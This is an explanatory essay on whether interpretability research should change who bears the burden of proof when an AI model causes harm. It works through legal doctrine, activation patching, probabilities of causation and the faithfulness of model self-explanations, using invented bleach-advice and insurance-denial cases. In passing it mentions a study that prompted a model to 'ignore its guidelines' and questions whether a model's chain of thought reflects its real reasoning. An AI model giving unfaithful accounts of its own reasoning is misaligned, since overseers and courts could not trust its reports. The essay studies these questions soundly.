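# Should interpretability progress shift the burden of proof about model behavior?

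## Burdens of proof and the tools for looking inside a model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does by examining and altering the numbers inside it. A burden of proof is a rule about who has to prove a disputed fact and who loses if nobody can. Both matter when a court, regulator or company has to decide why an AI model acted as it did, or how it will act after release. Lawmakers have treated the difficulty of understanding these systems as a reason to help people who say that one of them caused harm. Research that makes the systems easier to understand is therefore relevant to how the burden of proof is assigned.

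In a hypothetical case, a man asks a chatbot how to get mold off his bathroom tiles. The model tells him to mix bleach with vinegar, which gives off chlorine gas, and he spends three nights in the hospital. He says the model was defective. The developer (the company that trained the model and holds its weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training) says his prompt caused the answer, because he had told the model to write as a 1950s household columnist and leave out safety warnings. The transcript is consistent with both explanations, which raises the question of who has to prove what.

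### The parts of a burden of proof

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two burdens, which Justice Sandra Day O'Connor distinguished in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for the court to consider a question. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the decision-maker remains unconvinced.

In the bathroom case, both burdens start with the man, who is the claimant. His transcript and hospital records show what the model wrote and what followed. He also needs evidence of a defect, perhaps an engineer's report that the model gives the same advice to people who never mention a columnist. If he has none, a judge can end the case before the developer has explained anything. If the case continues and the judge still cannot decide whether a defect or the prompt explains the advice, he loses, because the burden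 of persuasion ordinarily falls on whoever asks the court for something.

Whether the developer has to prove anything may depend on its reply. If it merely denies that a defect produced the answer, it has nothing to prove. If it argues that the product was misused, a court might treat that as a separate defense, and defendants commonly have to prove their own defenses.

The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be. Most civil claims need only be more likely true than not. Some need "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Raising or lowering the standard can change who wins even when the burden stays on the same party.

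A rebuttable presumption is a fact that the decision-maker takes as true until the other side disproves it. Suppose a legislature passed a law for cases like the man's, requiring courts to presume a defect once a user shows that a chatbot gave dangerous instructions and that following them hurt him. How much the developer must then do depends on the kind of presumption. Under *Rule 301* of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, the developer would have to produce evidence against the presumed fact, but the burden of persuasion would stay with the man. The Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301* explains how this works. If the developer offers too little evidence for a reasonable person to doubt the defect, the court must treat the defect as proved. If it offers enough, the man must persuade the court that the defect exists.

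The drafters of the federal rule had wanted a stronger version, which made the opposing party prove that the presumed fact was false. They thought a presumption that disappeared at the first contrary evidence had too little effect. A House committee replied that the draft gave presumptions too much force, and Congress decided to shift only the burden of producing evidence. The drafters' notes discuss two railroad cases that involved a similar difference. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi statute that treated an injury from a running train as initial evidence of the railroad's negligence, partly because the railroad only had to produce some evidence in reply. In 1929 the Court struck down a Georgia statute that made the railroad pay unless it proved that it had taken care. The drafters found the two decisions hard to reconcile and doubted that a modern court would follow the later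 one. Still, a proposal to "shift the burden" to AI developers could follow either statute. Developers would be much better off under the Mississippi approach, where they would only have to produce some evidence, than under the Georgia approach, where they would lose whenever the cause stayed unclear.

### When the burden changes the result

*Schaffer* is a rare case in which the outcome changed with the burden of persuasion while the evidence stayed the same. The parents of Brian Schaffer, who had learning disabilities, challenged a Maryland school district's education plan for him and asked the district to pay for a private school. After a three-day hearing with ten witnesses and more than fifty exhibits, the administrative judge put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then put the burden on the district. The administrative judge reconsidered, found the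 evidence exactly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court returned the burden to the parents because they were the party seeking relief. O'Connor remarked that very few cases end in such a balance, and Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented on other grounds, agreed that they should be rare.

Arithmetic shows why the remark holds and when it stops holding. Let q be the probability the judge assigns, after hearing everything, to a defect having caused the bleach answer. Let s be the probability that the standard of proof requires.

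- If the man bears the burden, he wins only when q is greater than s.
- If the developer bears it, the developer wins only when 1 − q is greater than s, so the man wins whenever q is at least 1 − s.

The two rules disagree only when q lies between 1 − s and s. Under "more likely than not", s is 0.5 and that range shrinks to a single point, where the evidence is exactly balanced, as it was in the *Schaffer* hearing. If s were 0.75, the range would run from 0.25 to 0.75, and the choice of who bears the burden would settle many disputes. This is a simplification, because courts seldom attach numbers to their standards and judges do not think in exact probabilities. But it shows that a burden of persuasion matters most when the standard is high and the evidence is thin.

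The burden of proof may also affect conduct long before a hearing. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Schaffer*, observed that the school district offered Brian a suitable program only after a court had given it the burden. This is one family's experience, and the majority wrote only that the offer came around the same time as the ruling. Still, the effect is plausible, because an organization that expects to have to justify a decision has a reason to prepare its justification early.

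In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) write that most legal systems have a burden of proof because a judge may not leave a case undecided when the evidence is insufficient or contradictory. They add that some exceptions favor weaker parties, such as consumers, and that courts can consider how hard it is to prove a negative.

### Safe to release, or the cause of a failure

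Disputes about AI models raise two questions that are easy to run together. Is this model safe to release? What caused this failure?

The man's lawsuit is about why one answer to one prompt went wrong, which a court or an accident investigator decides afterward. The question of whether to release a model comes up earlier, inside the company or before a regulator, and covers everything the model might do for millions of people whose prompts nobody has yet seen. A developer may try to answer it with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety is hard to prove because it is largely a claim that certain things will not happen.

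Answering one question may not answer the other. Engineers might work out exactly why the model recommended vinegar and still know nothing about how it handles questions on medicines. Releasing the model might also be justified because it gives dangerous advice less often than any rival, even if a defect in it put this man in the hospital.

The burden of proof matters more when the standard of proof is high. Suppose a regulator wants 99 percent confidence before it acts. If the developer has to prove safety, hardly any model will be released without very strong evidence. If the regulator has to prove danger, hardly any model will be blocked. Whenever the probability that a model is safe falls between 1 and 99 percent, as it probably does in most real assessments of new models, the outcome depends on who bears the burden. In an ordinary civil claim, which only has to be shown more likely than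 not, the burden seldom matters at the end of a full hearing, although it can still matter a good deal for a claimant who cannot obtain evidence in the first place.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits the man's prompt, and any instructions the developer has placed before it, into tokens and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer uses the weights to recalculate every list and mix in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers at the last word of the prompt can reflect the tiles, the mold and the columnist. These intermediate numbers are the activations. The model computes new activations for each input, using the same weights for every user.

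After the last layer the model assigns a score z to every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the "temperature", a setting outside the weights. A low value concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. Software usually samples the next token, meaning that it draws one at random according to these probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

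Sampling matters when assigning a cause. Suppose that after "mix the bleach with" the model gives "water" a probability of 0.90 and "vinegar" 0.04. Then about one in twenty-five users who reach that point gets the advice that injured the man. If the developer reruns the man's prompt once in front of a judge and the model writes "water", that shows very little, because "water" is the likely result even in a model that sometimes recommends vinegar.

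Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. The model generates this text token by token, as it does the answer, and each token becomes input for what follows, so the reasoning can influence the answer. If the man's log contained the line "the user wants a period voice, so no warnings", that would help the developer. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning is what researchers call faithful, meaning that it matches the computation behind the answer.

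Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. One of their examples is a small model that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person might do such sums with simple carrying, but the model had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, a tool for breaking signals into waves. Its correct answers did not reveal this method, and researchers worked it out only afterwards.

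### Evidence from outside and from inside

Black-box evidence comes from a model's inputs and outputs. It includes the transcript, the chain of thought if the developer discloses it, and the results of rerunning the model. White-box evidence comes from the model's weights or activations.

The man can collect a fair amount of black-box evidence with an ordinary account if the developer still offers the same version of the model. He could delete the columnist instruction, ask his question five hundred times and count the dangerous answers. White-box evidence requires the weights. Some developers publish theirs, so any competent expert can examine them. If a developer keeps its weights private, the man needs its cooperation or a court order.

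An engineer can read a model's activations or alter them. She reads them by recording them and looking for patterns that accompany something people recognize. For example, she might find a pattern that appears when the model processes text about poisonous gas, then check whether it appeared while the model wrote the man's answer. To alter them, she changes some of the activations and runs the model again. She might suppress a pattern associated with the columnist persona and see whether the safety warning returns. Changing one thing and rerunning the model is called an intervention. The man's edited prompt was also an intervention, and it required no access to the model's internals. A reading can show that information about toxic gas was present in the model, but an intervention tests more directly whether that information affected the answer.

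The goals of interpretability research only partly match what a lawsuit needs. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring a model for signs of dangerous processing and modifying its mechanisms as separate goals. They also distinguish older interpretability research, which aimed to explain why a model made one particular decision, from mechanistic interpretability, which aims to explain how a model solves a general class of problems. The man's lawyer needs an explanation of one decision, while a regulator considering a release would care more about the general class.

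### Why opacity has eased the burden

Long before AI, courts made allowances for people who could not see what had happened to them. In the California Supreme Court's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient went under anesthetic for an operation and woke with an injury to another part of his body. The court held that the doctors and nurses who had charge of him owed an initial explanation. It quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who justified such a presumption by arguing that the chief evidence of the true cause is accessible to the defendant but not to the injured person.

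The allowance has limits. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the Schaffers about facts known mainly to the school, though it called this their most plausible argument. Parents already had the right to see the school's records and to get an independent evaluation, at public expense if they disagreed with the school's. The majority reasoned that access to evidence and to an expert had addressed the parents' disadvantage, so the burden did not need to shift.

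European proposals applied the same concern to AI. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) kept the general rule that victims must prove what caused their harm, but listed factors that could justify easing that burden, including how far anyone can trace and understand the technology's processes after the event. In its proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022), the European Commission argued that opacity could make it excessively difficult to prove that a specific input had caused a specific harmful output. It proposed a limited presumption of causation. For high-risk systems, a defendant could avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025, as the European Parliament's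 *AI liability directive* file records, but the exception shows how a change in a system's opacity could alter a legal result even if the rule stayed the same.

But "opacity" covers two different problems here. The staff in *Ybarra* had been in the operating room and could presumably say what they saw. An AI developer may have every weight and every log and still be unable to explain the bleach answer. Better interpretability tools would make the answer easier for the developer to explain, but they wouldn't by themselves give a claimant access to the evidence. If the tools require private weights, they could even widen the gap in what the two parties know, since the developer would learn what happened and the man would not. If a court let his expert run the same tools, that gap would narrow, and he might be able to meet a burden of proof that he can't meet now.

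## What it takes to say what caused a specific output

Suppose the court does let the man's expert examine the model that told him to mix bleach with vinegar. Across thousands of household questions, she finds a mechanism that makes the model more likely to recommend dangerous mixtures when a user asks for an old-fashioned voice. This finding is about the model in general and doesn't yet explain his answer, because the model sometimes recommends bleach and vinegar without this mechanism contributing, and his may have been one of those times.

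General causation means that a mechanism tends to produce a kind of output, while singular causation means that it produced a particular output. US courts call singular causation "specific causation" in cases about toxic substances. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, explain to judges that studies of disease in groups examine whether a substance can cause a disease, not whether it caused the disease in a particular person. According to *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025), researchers have studied general causation widely but have done much less work on finding the causes of single events.

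Engineers have a large advantage over doctors here because they can run an AI model again. The most influential formal theory of singular causation, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, defines what counts as a cause given a complete model of the individual case. *From Type to Token* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't explain how to get such a model from population data. No doctor has a complete model of a patient, but an engineer with the weights, prompt and settings has every equation behind the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) notes that this makes it easy to change one part of a network and see what follows. The hard part is deciding which of the model's numbers to treat as one factor and what to replace them with.

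### Four candidate causes of one answer

Under the but-for test, the usual test for the cause of a specific event, a factor caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. At least four kinds of factor could pass that test for the bleach answer.

- **The prompt.** Without the columnist instruction, the model might have recommended plain water. The man can check this with an ordinary account.
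- **An internal state.** The activations may have contained a pattern for the columnist persona that pushed warnings aside. Checking this requires the weights.
- **Something in training.** Old household manuals in the training text may have taught the model the recipe. A proper check means training the model again without them, which is seldom practical for a large model.
- **A human decision.** The developer may have released the model without a filter for recipes that give off toxic gas. An engineer can add the filter and see whether it catches the answer.

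All four could be but-for causes of the same answer. The instruction may have mattered only because it activated the persona, and the persona may have existed only because of manuals that somebody chose to include. So the developer could prove that the prompt caused the answer without disproving a defect. The law of causation determines which of several causes carries legal responsibility.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces one real output, chatbots' denial that they are conscious, unusually far back. It uses small models whose developers had published the training text and saved versions from each stage. The prompt clearly mattered. One model with about a billion weights denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when prompted to ignore its guidelines. Training also mattered. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared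 about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for the general text this model was first trained on, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues used later. After training on those dialogues, the probability that the model would complete "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings" rose from 0.0013 to about 0.25. People had selected the dialogues, so their choices also contributed to the output.

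None of that settled whether an internal state also contributed. Šekrst writes that fully explaining where a sentence got its form leaves open whether something else helped produce it. Comparing the model before and after training on the dialogues shows that this stage changed its answers. But nobody retrained it with only the stock phrase removed, so the evidence that the phrase itself was responsible is weaker.

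Linking separate findings into a chain is also risky. In an example Mueller borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. Yet the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved, so survival does not depend on the boulder. Similarly, an expert might show that the manuals produced the persona and that the persona produced the bleach answer. She would still have to test whether a model trained without the manuals gives different advice. Mueller expects such chains to fail often in neural networks because many routes connect an early component to a later one.

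### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching, a standard way to test an internal state, replaces some of the activations in one run with activations from another and measures how the output changes. The method is easiest to follow when the output is a single word, as in another invented case. An insurer uses a model to sort claims for lost luggage, and the model answers either "deny" or "approve". A woman's file mentions an earlier claim, and the model answers "deny". She suspects that the earlier claim led to the denial.

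The method, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay it out, goes roughly like this:

1. The engineer runs the model on the real file and records the score for "deny" minus the score for "approve". This is the logit difference, and here it is 2.0. Researchers call this the clean run.
2. She writes a contrast file that matches the real one except that it reports no earlier claim. She runs the model on it and saves the activations. The logit difference is −1.0, so the model now leans toward "approve".
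3. She chooses a component to test, such as one layer's output at the words about the earlier claim.
4. She runs the real file again, but overwrites that component's activations with the saved ones and lets the model compute everything after them as usual. The logit difference is 0.5.
5. She repeats the procedure for other components to see which of them matter.

To compare components, she divides the change that the patch made by the whole gap between the two files:

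normalized effect = (clean − patched) / (clean − contrast) = (2.0 − 0.5) / (2.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.5

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that patching this component alone moved the output all the way to the contrast result. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining models that score answers, uses the same scale, so 1.0 means the patch fully removed a preference.

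The engineer can also patch in the opposite direction, copying activations from the real file into the contrast run and measuring how much of the "deny" returns. Zhang and Nanda (2023) use this version in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* and divide by the same gap. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Putting contrast activations into the real run tests whether the original activations were necessary to keep the output, and putting real activations into the contrast run tests whether they were sufficient to restore it.

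### From an effect size to a probability

Even with the suspected state replaced, the model would still usually have denied her claim, although an effect of 0.5 may suggest that the earlier claim was half responsible for the denial. With only two possible answers and a temperature of 1, the probability of "deny" is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the logit difference. That probability is 0.88 in the real run and 0.62 after patching.

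The but-for test asks how likely it is that this denial would not have happened without the state. Statisticians call that the probability of necessity, which *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) credits to work by Pearl in 1999. To derive it, imagine running the real file 1,000 times. The model denies the claim in 881 runs. If the engineer could replay those same runs with the patch, it would deny the claim in 622. Assume that the patch never turns an "approve" into a "deny". Then all 622 patched denials come from runs that were denials anyway, and the patch changed the other 259:

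probability of necessity = (0.881 − 0.622) / 0.881 = 0.29

The calculation assumes that the patch only ever pushes runs in one direction, which is called monotonicity. It also assumes no confounding, meaning that the runs with the state and the runs without it don't differ in anything else that affects the answer. Confounding is a serious worry in medicine, where people who take a drug may differ from people who don't, but it is less of one here because the engineer sets the activations herself and holds everything else fixed.

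The state's probability of necessity, 0.29, is well below "more likely than not". The state also fails the test some US courts have used for toxic substances, which requires that exposure at least doubled the risk. In 2004, a federal court in California required a doubling of risk to prove specific causation in litigation over silicone breast implants. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* lists similar rulings, including a 2001 ruling in which a New York federal court noted that epidemiological evidence had to show a relative risk above two to be sufficient. The relative risk is the probability of the outcome with the factor divided by the probability without it. Under the assumptions above, the probability of necessity equals 1 − 1/(relative risk), so it exceeds 0.5 exactly when the relative risk exceeds 2. In the luggage case,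 the relative risk is 0.881 / 0.622, or about 1.4. To reach 2, the patch would have to lower the probability of "deny" to about 0.44, a normalized effect of about 0.75.

That threshold of 0.75 applies only to this file. The same normalized effect can go with very different probabilities of necessity, depending on how strongly the model favored "deny" to begin with:

| Logit difference: real | Contrast | Patched | Normalized effect | P("deny"), real | P("deny"), patched | Probability of necessity |
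|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.01 |
| 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for research, partly because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. That is a good reason for an engineer looking for components to use logits, but a court that wants to know whether the woman would otherwise have received her money needs the probabilities.

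The ratio can also understate the probability of causation. If the patch does turn some runs from "approve" to "deny", those new denials offset some of the denials it prevented. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) shows that without monotonicity the ratio gives only a lower bound. The upper bound here is the share of patched runs that end in "approve" divided by the share of real runs that end in "deny", or 0.378 / 0.881 = 0.43. The true value is between 0.29 and 0.43, so the woman's argument fails on this evidence even at the upper bound.

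If the patch had instead brought the probability of "deny" to 0.50, the bounds on the probability that the state caused the output would be 0.43 and 0.57, so the evidence would not show whether that probability was above one half. A strict doubling test would reject the causal claim, although the state might well have been the more likely cause. For this reason *Probabilities of Causation* calls the courts' practice a conservative reading of "more probable than not". A relative risk above two is good evidence of specific causation if there is no confounding, but a lower one doesn't disprove it.

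Another objection is that a substance may only hasten a disease that people would have developed anyway, in which case a study that counts cases over a lifetime shows little extra risk. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) reports that the judges' manual and the American Law Institute both raise this problem, and replies that researchers can calculate the risk within specific periods after exposure. The same problem could arise with an AI agent that takes hundreds of steps. If a state makes the agent delete a file at step 3 that it would otherwise have deleted at step 300, counting how many finished runs include the deletion shows no effect, but counting deletions by step would show one.

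### When two mechanisms are each enough

Suppose the woman's file also lacks a receipt, and either the missing receipt or the earlier claim is enough to make the model answer "deny". The engineer patches the state for the earlier claim, and the answer stays "deny". She restores it and patches the state for the receipt, with the same result. Neither one caused the denial according to the but-for test, which can't be right.

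Philosophers call this overdetermination. In an example from *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), Bob dies of poison that both Jane and Julie gave him. The Halpern–Pearl theory handles many such cases by testing whether Jane's poison would have made a difference if Julie's had been absent. The paper finds that the theory does better than the but-for test in one case it examines, but identifies an anomaly in how the theory separates overdetermination from cases where one cause takes effect first.

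An engineer can apply the same idea by patching both states together, or by inserting each one separately into a run where the model approves. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two-mechanism case as an OR gate, a circuit that switches on if either input is on. Patching contrast activations into the real run one at a time reveals neither input, while patching real activations into the contrast run one at a time reveals both. The results are reversed for an AND gate, which needs both inputs. An engineer who patches in only one direction can therefore miss a cause that the other direction would reveal.

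It isn't clear how often this happens in practice. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated truly simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Redundant components are common, but their contributions usually add up, so removing one still has a measurable effect. A developer who argues that a suspected state made no difference should at least have to rule out a second sufficient mechanism.

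### When other components compensate

Removing a component, or ablation, can also mislead because the rest of the network may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which named this behavior, found that disabling one attention layer caused another to make up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behavior in many later-layer attention heads, which move information between tokens, although the compensation was incomplete.

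In a well-studied example, GPT-2 small, an early language model, is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changed the logit difference between the names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. An expert who removed only the first three would conclude that they hardly mattered.

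Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. If that's right, the main heads produced "Mary" in the original run, even though the model would have written "Mary" without them. Mueller compares such cases to two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, yet the but-for test doesn't identify her as the cause, because Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

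Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a different explanation. They gave four models true and false statements to judge and found that one or two neurons carried between 53 and 57 percent of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting those neurons' signal, they weakened it by degrees and measured how later components responded. A dormant backup should do nothing until the signal falls far enough and then switch on. Most of the components responded along a straight line:

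contribution to the verdict = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal, with 1 as normal, 0 as removed and −1 as reversed. "Own" is what the component contributes regardless of that signal, and γ is a fixed number for each component. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative γ. The researchers call these 52 components counterweights because they were already pushing against the main signal in the normal run.

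Suppose the main neuron adds 3 to the score for "deny" and a counterweight subtracts 1, for a total of 2. If an engineer removes the main neuron's signal, the counterweight also stops subtracting, so the score drops by only 2. That understates the neuron's contribution by a third.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the GPT-2 name circuit and found that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the line, and that all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues still describe dormant backups in the same circuit, so the mechanism remains in dispute. Both accounts imply that a small effect from a single ablation is weak evidence that a component was unimportant. They differ on what the other components were doing in the original run, which is what a singular claim is about. All of these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones.

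### The choice of contrast

Every patching result depends on what the engineer substitutes for the original state. Heimersheim and Nanda compare, for example, "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that track which leader is in question, but misses those that make the model answer with a country at all, because a country completes both prompts.

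In the luggage case, the engineer compared the woman's file with one that reported no earlier claim. The insurer's expert might prefer to compare it with a file reporting an earlier claim that the insurer had found fully justified. Suppose the logit difference is 1.0 on that file and 1.5 after patching from it. The normalized effect is again 0.5, but the probability of "deny" falls only to 0.82 and the probability of necessity is 0.07. The two experts have asked different but-for questions, and neither has made a mistake. The engineer asked about having any earlier claim, and the insurer's expert asked about having a suspicious one. A court would have to decide which question the dispute is about before comparing their numbers.

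The choice of contrast can affect the result even when the question stays the same. Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same early model, recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. In one set of tests they added random noise to the landmark's name, and in another they substituted a different landmark. The peak effect was two to five times higher with noise. On the Mary and John task, the two methods identified different sets of heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend substitution, since noise can push a model into conditions that never occur in normal use. Setting activations to zero carries a similar risk, because zero doesn't generally mean that information is absent.

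### Random sampling

Even a perfect patch doesn't remove the randomness in choosing a token. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a way to treat each token as determined by the prompt, the model and a set of random numbers. If investigators know which token appeared but not the random numbers, they can narrow those numbers down but can't recover them exactly, so they can only give probabilities for what the model would have written otherwise.

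In the luggage case, the model denies the claim with probability 0.62 in a fresh patched run. If the patched run used the same random numbers as the real run, that probability would be 0.71, because the model wrote "deny" in the real run, which is evidence that those numbers tend to produce that output. The remaining 0.29 is the probability of necessity.

If the insurer's software had saved its random numbers, the probability that the state was a but-for cause would go from 0.29 to either 0 or 1. The software might draw a number between 0 and 1 and write "deny" whenever the number is below the probability of "deny". If the saved number is 0.40, the model denies the claim with or without the patch, since 0.40 is below both 0.88 and 0.62. If it is 0.75, the patch changes the answer, so the state was a but-for cause. With more than two possible tokens, the result can depend on how the software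 converts random numbers into tokens, so investigators would also need the original code.

The insurer's choice of temperature can also change whether an internal state counts as a cause. At a temperature of zero, the model would always choose the answer with the higher score. The patched logit difference of 0.5 still favors "deny", so the model would have given that answer even with the patch, and the state would not have been a but-for cause.

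### When a causal finding applies to other cases

A finding about an average doesn't establish what happened in an individual case. Suppose patching a component has an average effect of 0.5 across 1,000 insurance files. The woman needs to know the effect in her own file, but the average would be the same whether the effect was 0.5 in every file or 1 in half of them and 0 in the rest.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a scheme from Pearl to sort claims about a model's internals into three levels. An association claim is that a pattern accompanies an output. An intervention claim is that changing the pattern changes the output, typically on average over a set of prompts. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in one particular run if the pattern had been different. Evidence for one level does not establish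 a claim at a higher level. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

Generalizing from one run is also difficult. An engineer might establish that replacing a state would have changed the answer for one file, but she would need further assumptions to extend that to other files. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state these assumptions and check whether they hold in the new setting. For example, they discuss a method that learns concepts by comparing pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them, however well it fits the data. Likewise, if every test file with an earlier claim also lacks a receipt, the engineer can't tell whether the component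 responds to the earlier claim or the missing receipt, and her finding may fail on a file with only one of the two. Joshi and colleagues also cite edits to models that stopped working when someone rephrased the prompt.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three assumptions behind activation patching. The chosen components must include all the causal routes to the output, the patch must not activate dormant circuits, and the measurement must reflect the property of interest. Patching only the main heads in GPT-2 violates at least the first assumption, because it leaves out the backup heads. None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu read had a section setting out such assumptions. They found no such section in a further 30 papers either, but their coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details, and could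 have missed assumptions stated later. The sample was small and Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately, so the audit shows that the gap exists but not how common it is.

### The model's own explanation

Asking the model would be much simpler. If the man asks the chatbot why it suggested vinegar, it may reply that he wanted a 1950s voice. Šekrst's paper proposes a standard for when a model's statement about itself counts as evidence of its internal workings.

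The statement has to stay the same when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning, and "I" has to refer to the system that is speaking. The statement must also meet one of two conditions about its origin. The first is that its wording was available in the training text but no stage of training made it the default reply. Šekrst argues that assistants now in use can't meet this condition because of post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. The second is that researchers show the statement depends on an internal state. They must identify that state by something other than its tendency to produce such statements, and altering it while the prompt stays fixed must change what the model reports.

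The requirement for independent identification prevents circular reasoning. Some researchers have built a "consciousness" pattern by subtracting activations that accompany denials of consciousness from those that accompany claims of it. Adding the pattern makes a model claim to be conscious. Because the pattern was built from such claims, the result shows only that a tendency to make a claim leads to the claim. Šekrst cites a 2025 experiment by Lindsey as a partial success. Lindsey inserted patterns for known concepts into a model's activations and checked whether the model reported them. Anthropic's Opus models did so about 20 percent of the time under favorable conditions, with almost no false reports.

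None of the statements that Šekrst tested met the standard. The models were small, and Šekrst describes the condition about internal states as unmet, which is weaker than showing that no state contributed. The paper places the burden of linking a statement to an internal state on whoever cites the statement as evidence. The paper is about claims of consciousness, but the same reasoning applies to a model's account of its motives. To use the chatbot's explanation as evidence, the man's opponent could identify the columnist pattern from other texts in that style, suppress it, and see whether the explanation changes. A change would show only that the explanation depends on the persona, and the opponent would need a separate test to show that the advice did too.

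### Matching the computation

An explanation can predict a model's outputs and still describe the wrong process. Anyone who assumed that the clock-arithmetic model added by carrying digits, as schoolchildren do, would still have predicted every correct answer. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call agreement on outputs behavioral faithfulness. They define explanatory faithfulness, over a given range of inputs, as the extent to which the intermediate values an explanation predicts at each layer closely match the model's actual activations.

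This is a demanding standard, and it suits disputes about causes better than a comparison of outputs does. But an explanation that matches closely over a range of inputs can still match poorly on one of them. Failures that lead to lawsuits often involve unusual prompts, where an explanation based on ordinary ones is most likely to be wrong. An expert who relies on the definition should therefore report both the average match and how well the explanation matches the activations in the disputed run.

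Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a model has a single underlying explanation for researchers to find. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. They point out that in biology, a correct account of a process can include both a cell and the molecules inside it, and that the best level of description depends on the purpose. So one expert might attribute the bleach answer to the columnist persona and another might attribute it to a group of neurons without contradicting each other. Their accounts can still be tested against each other. If the neurons make up the persona, suppressing either one, with the same prompt and random numbers, should change the answer in the same runs.

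## What current interpretability methods can show about a specific output

The woman with the lost luggage already suspected a particular state, so her engineer knew what to patch, but the man's expert has no suspected state to start from. Before she can test anything, she has to decide where to look among the thousands of activations behind every token of his dangerous answer. Several methods can help her, and how much she could say about the answer depends largely on whether a method only reads activations or also alters them. Most of the best results come from developers studying their own models, often on examples they selected, so an expert with a disputed answer should expect to do worse.

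### Probes and lenses

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. To build one for poisonous gas, the expert would collect some passages about toxic gases and some about other things. She would record the activations h at one layer and fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out near 1 for the gas passages and near 0 for the rest. Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. She would check the probe on passages she had held back from training, then run it along the man's transcript.

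A probe score of 0.97 at the word "vinegar" shows that the activations there resemble those that accompany text about toxic gas. This is an association, the weakest of the three levels in the scheme Joshi and colleagues use. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with the topic, such as the names of chemicals.

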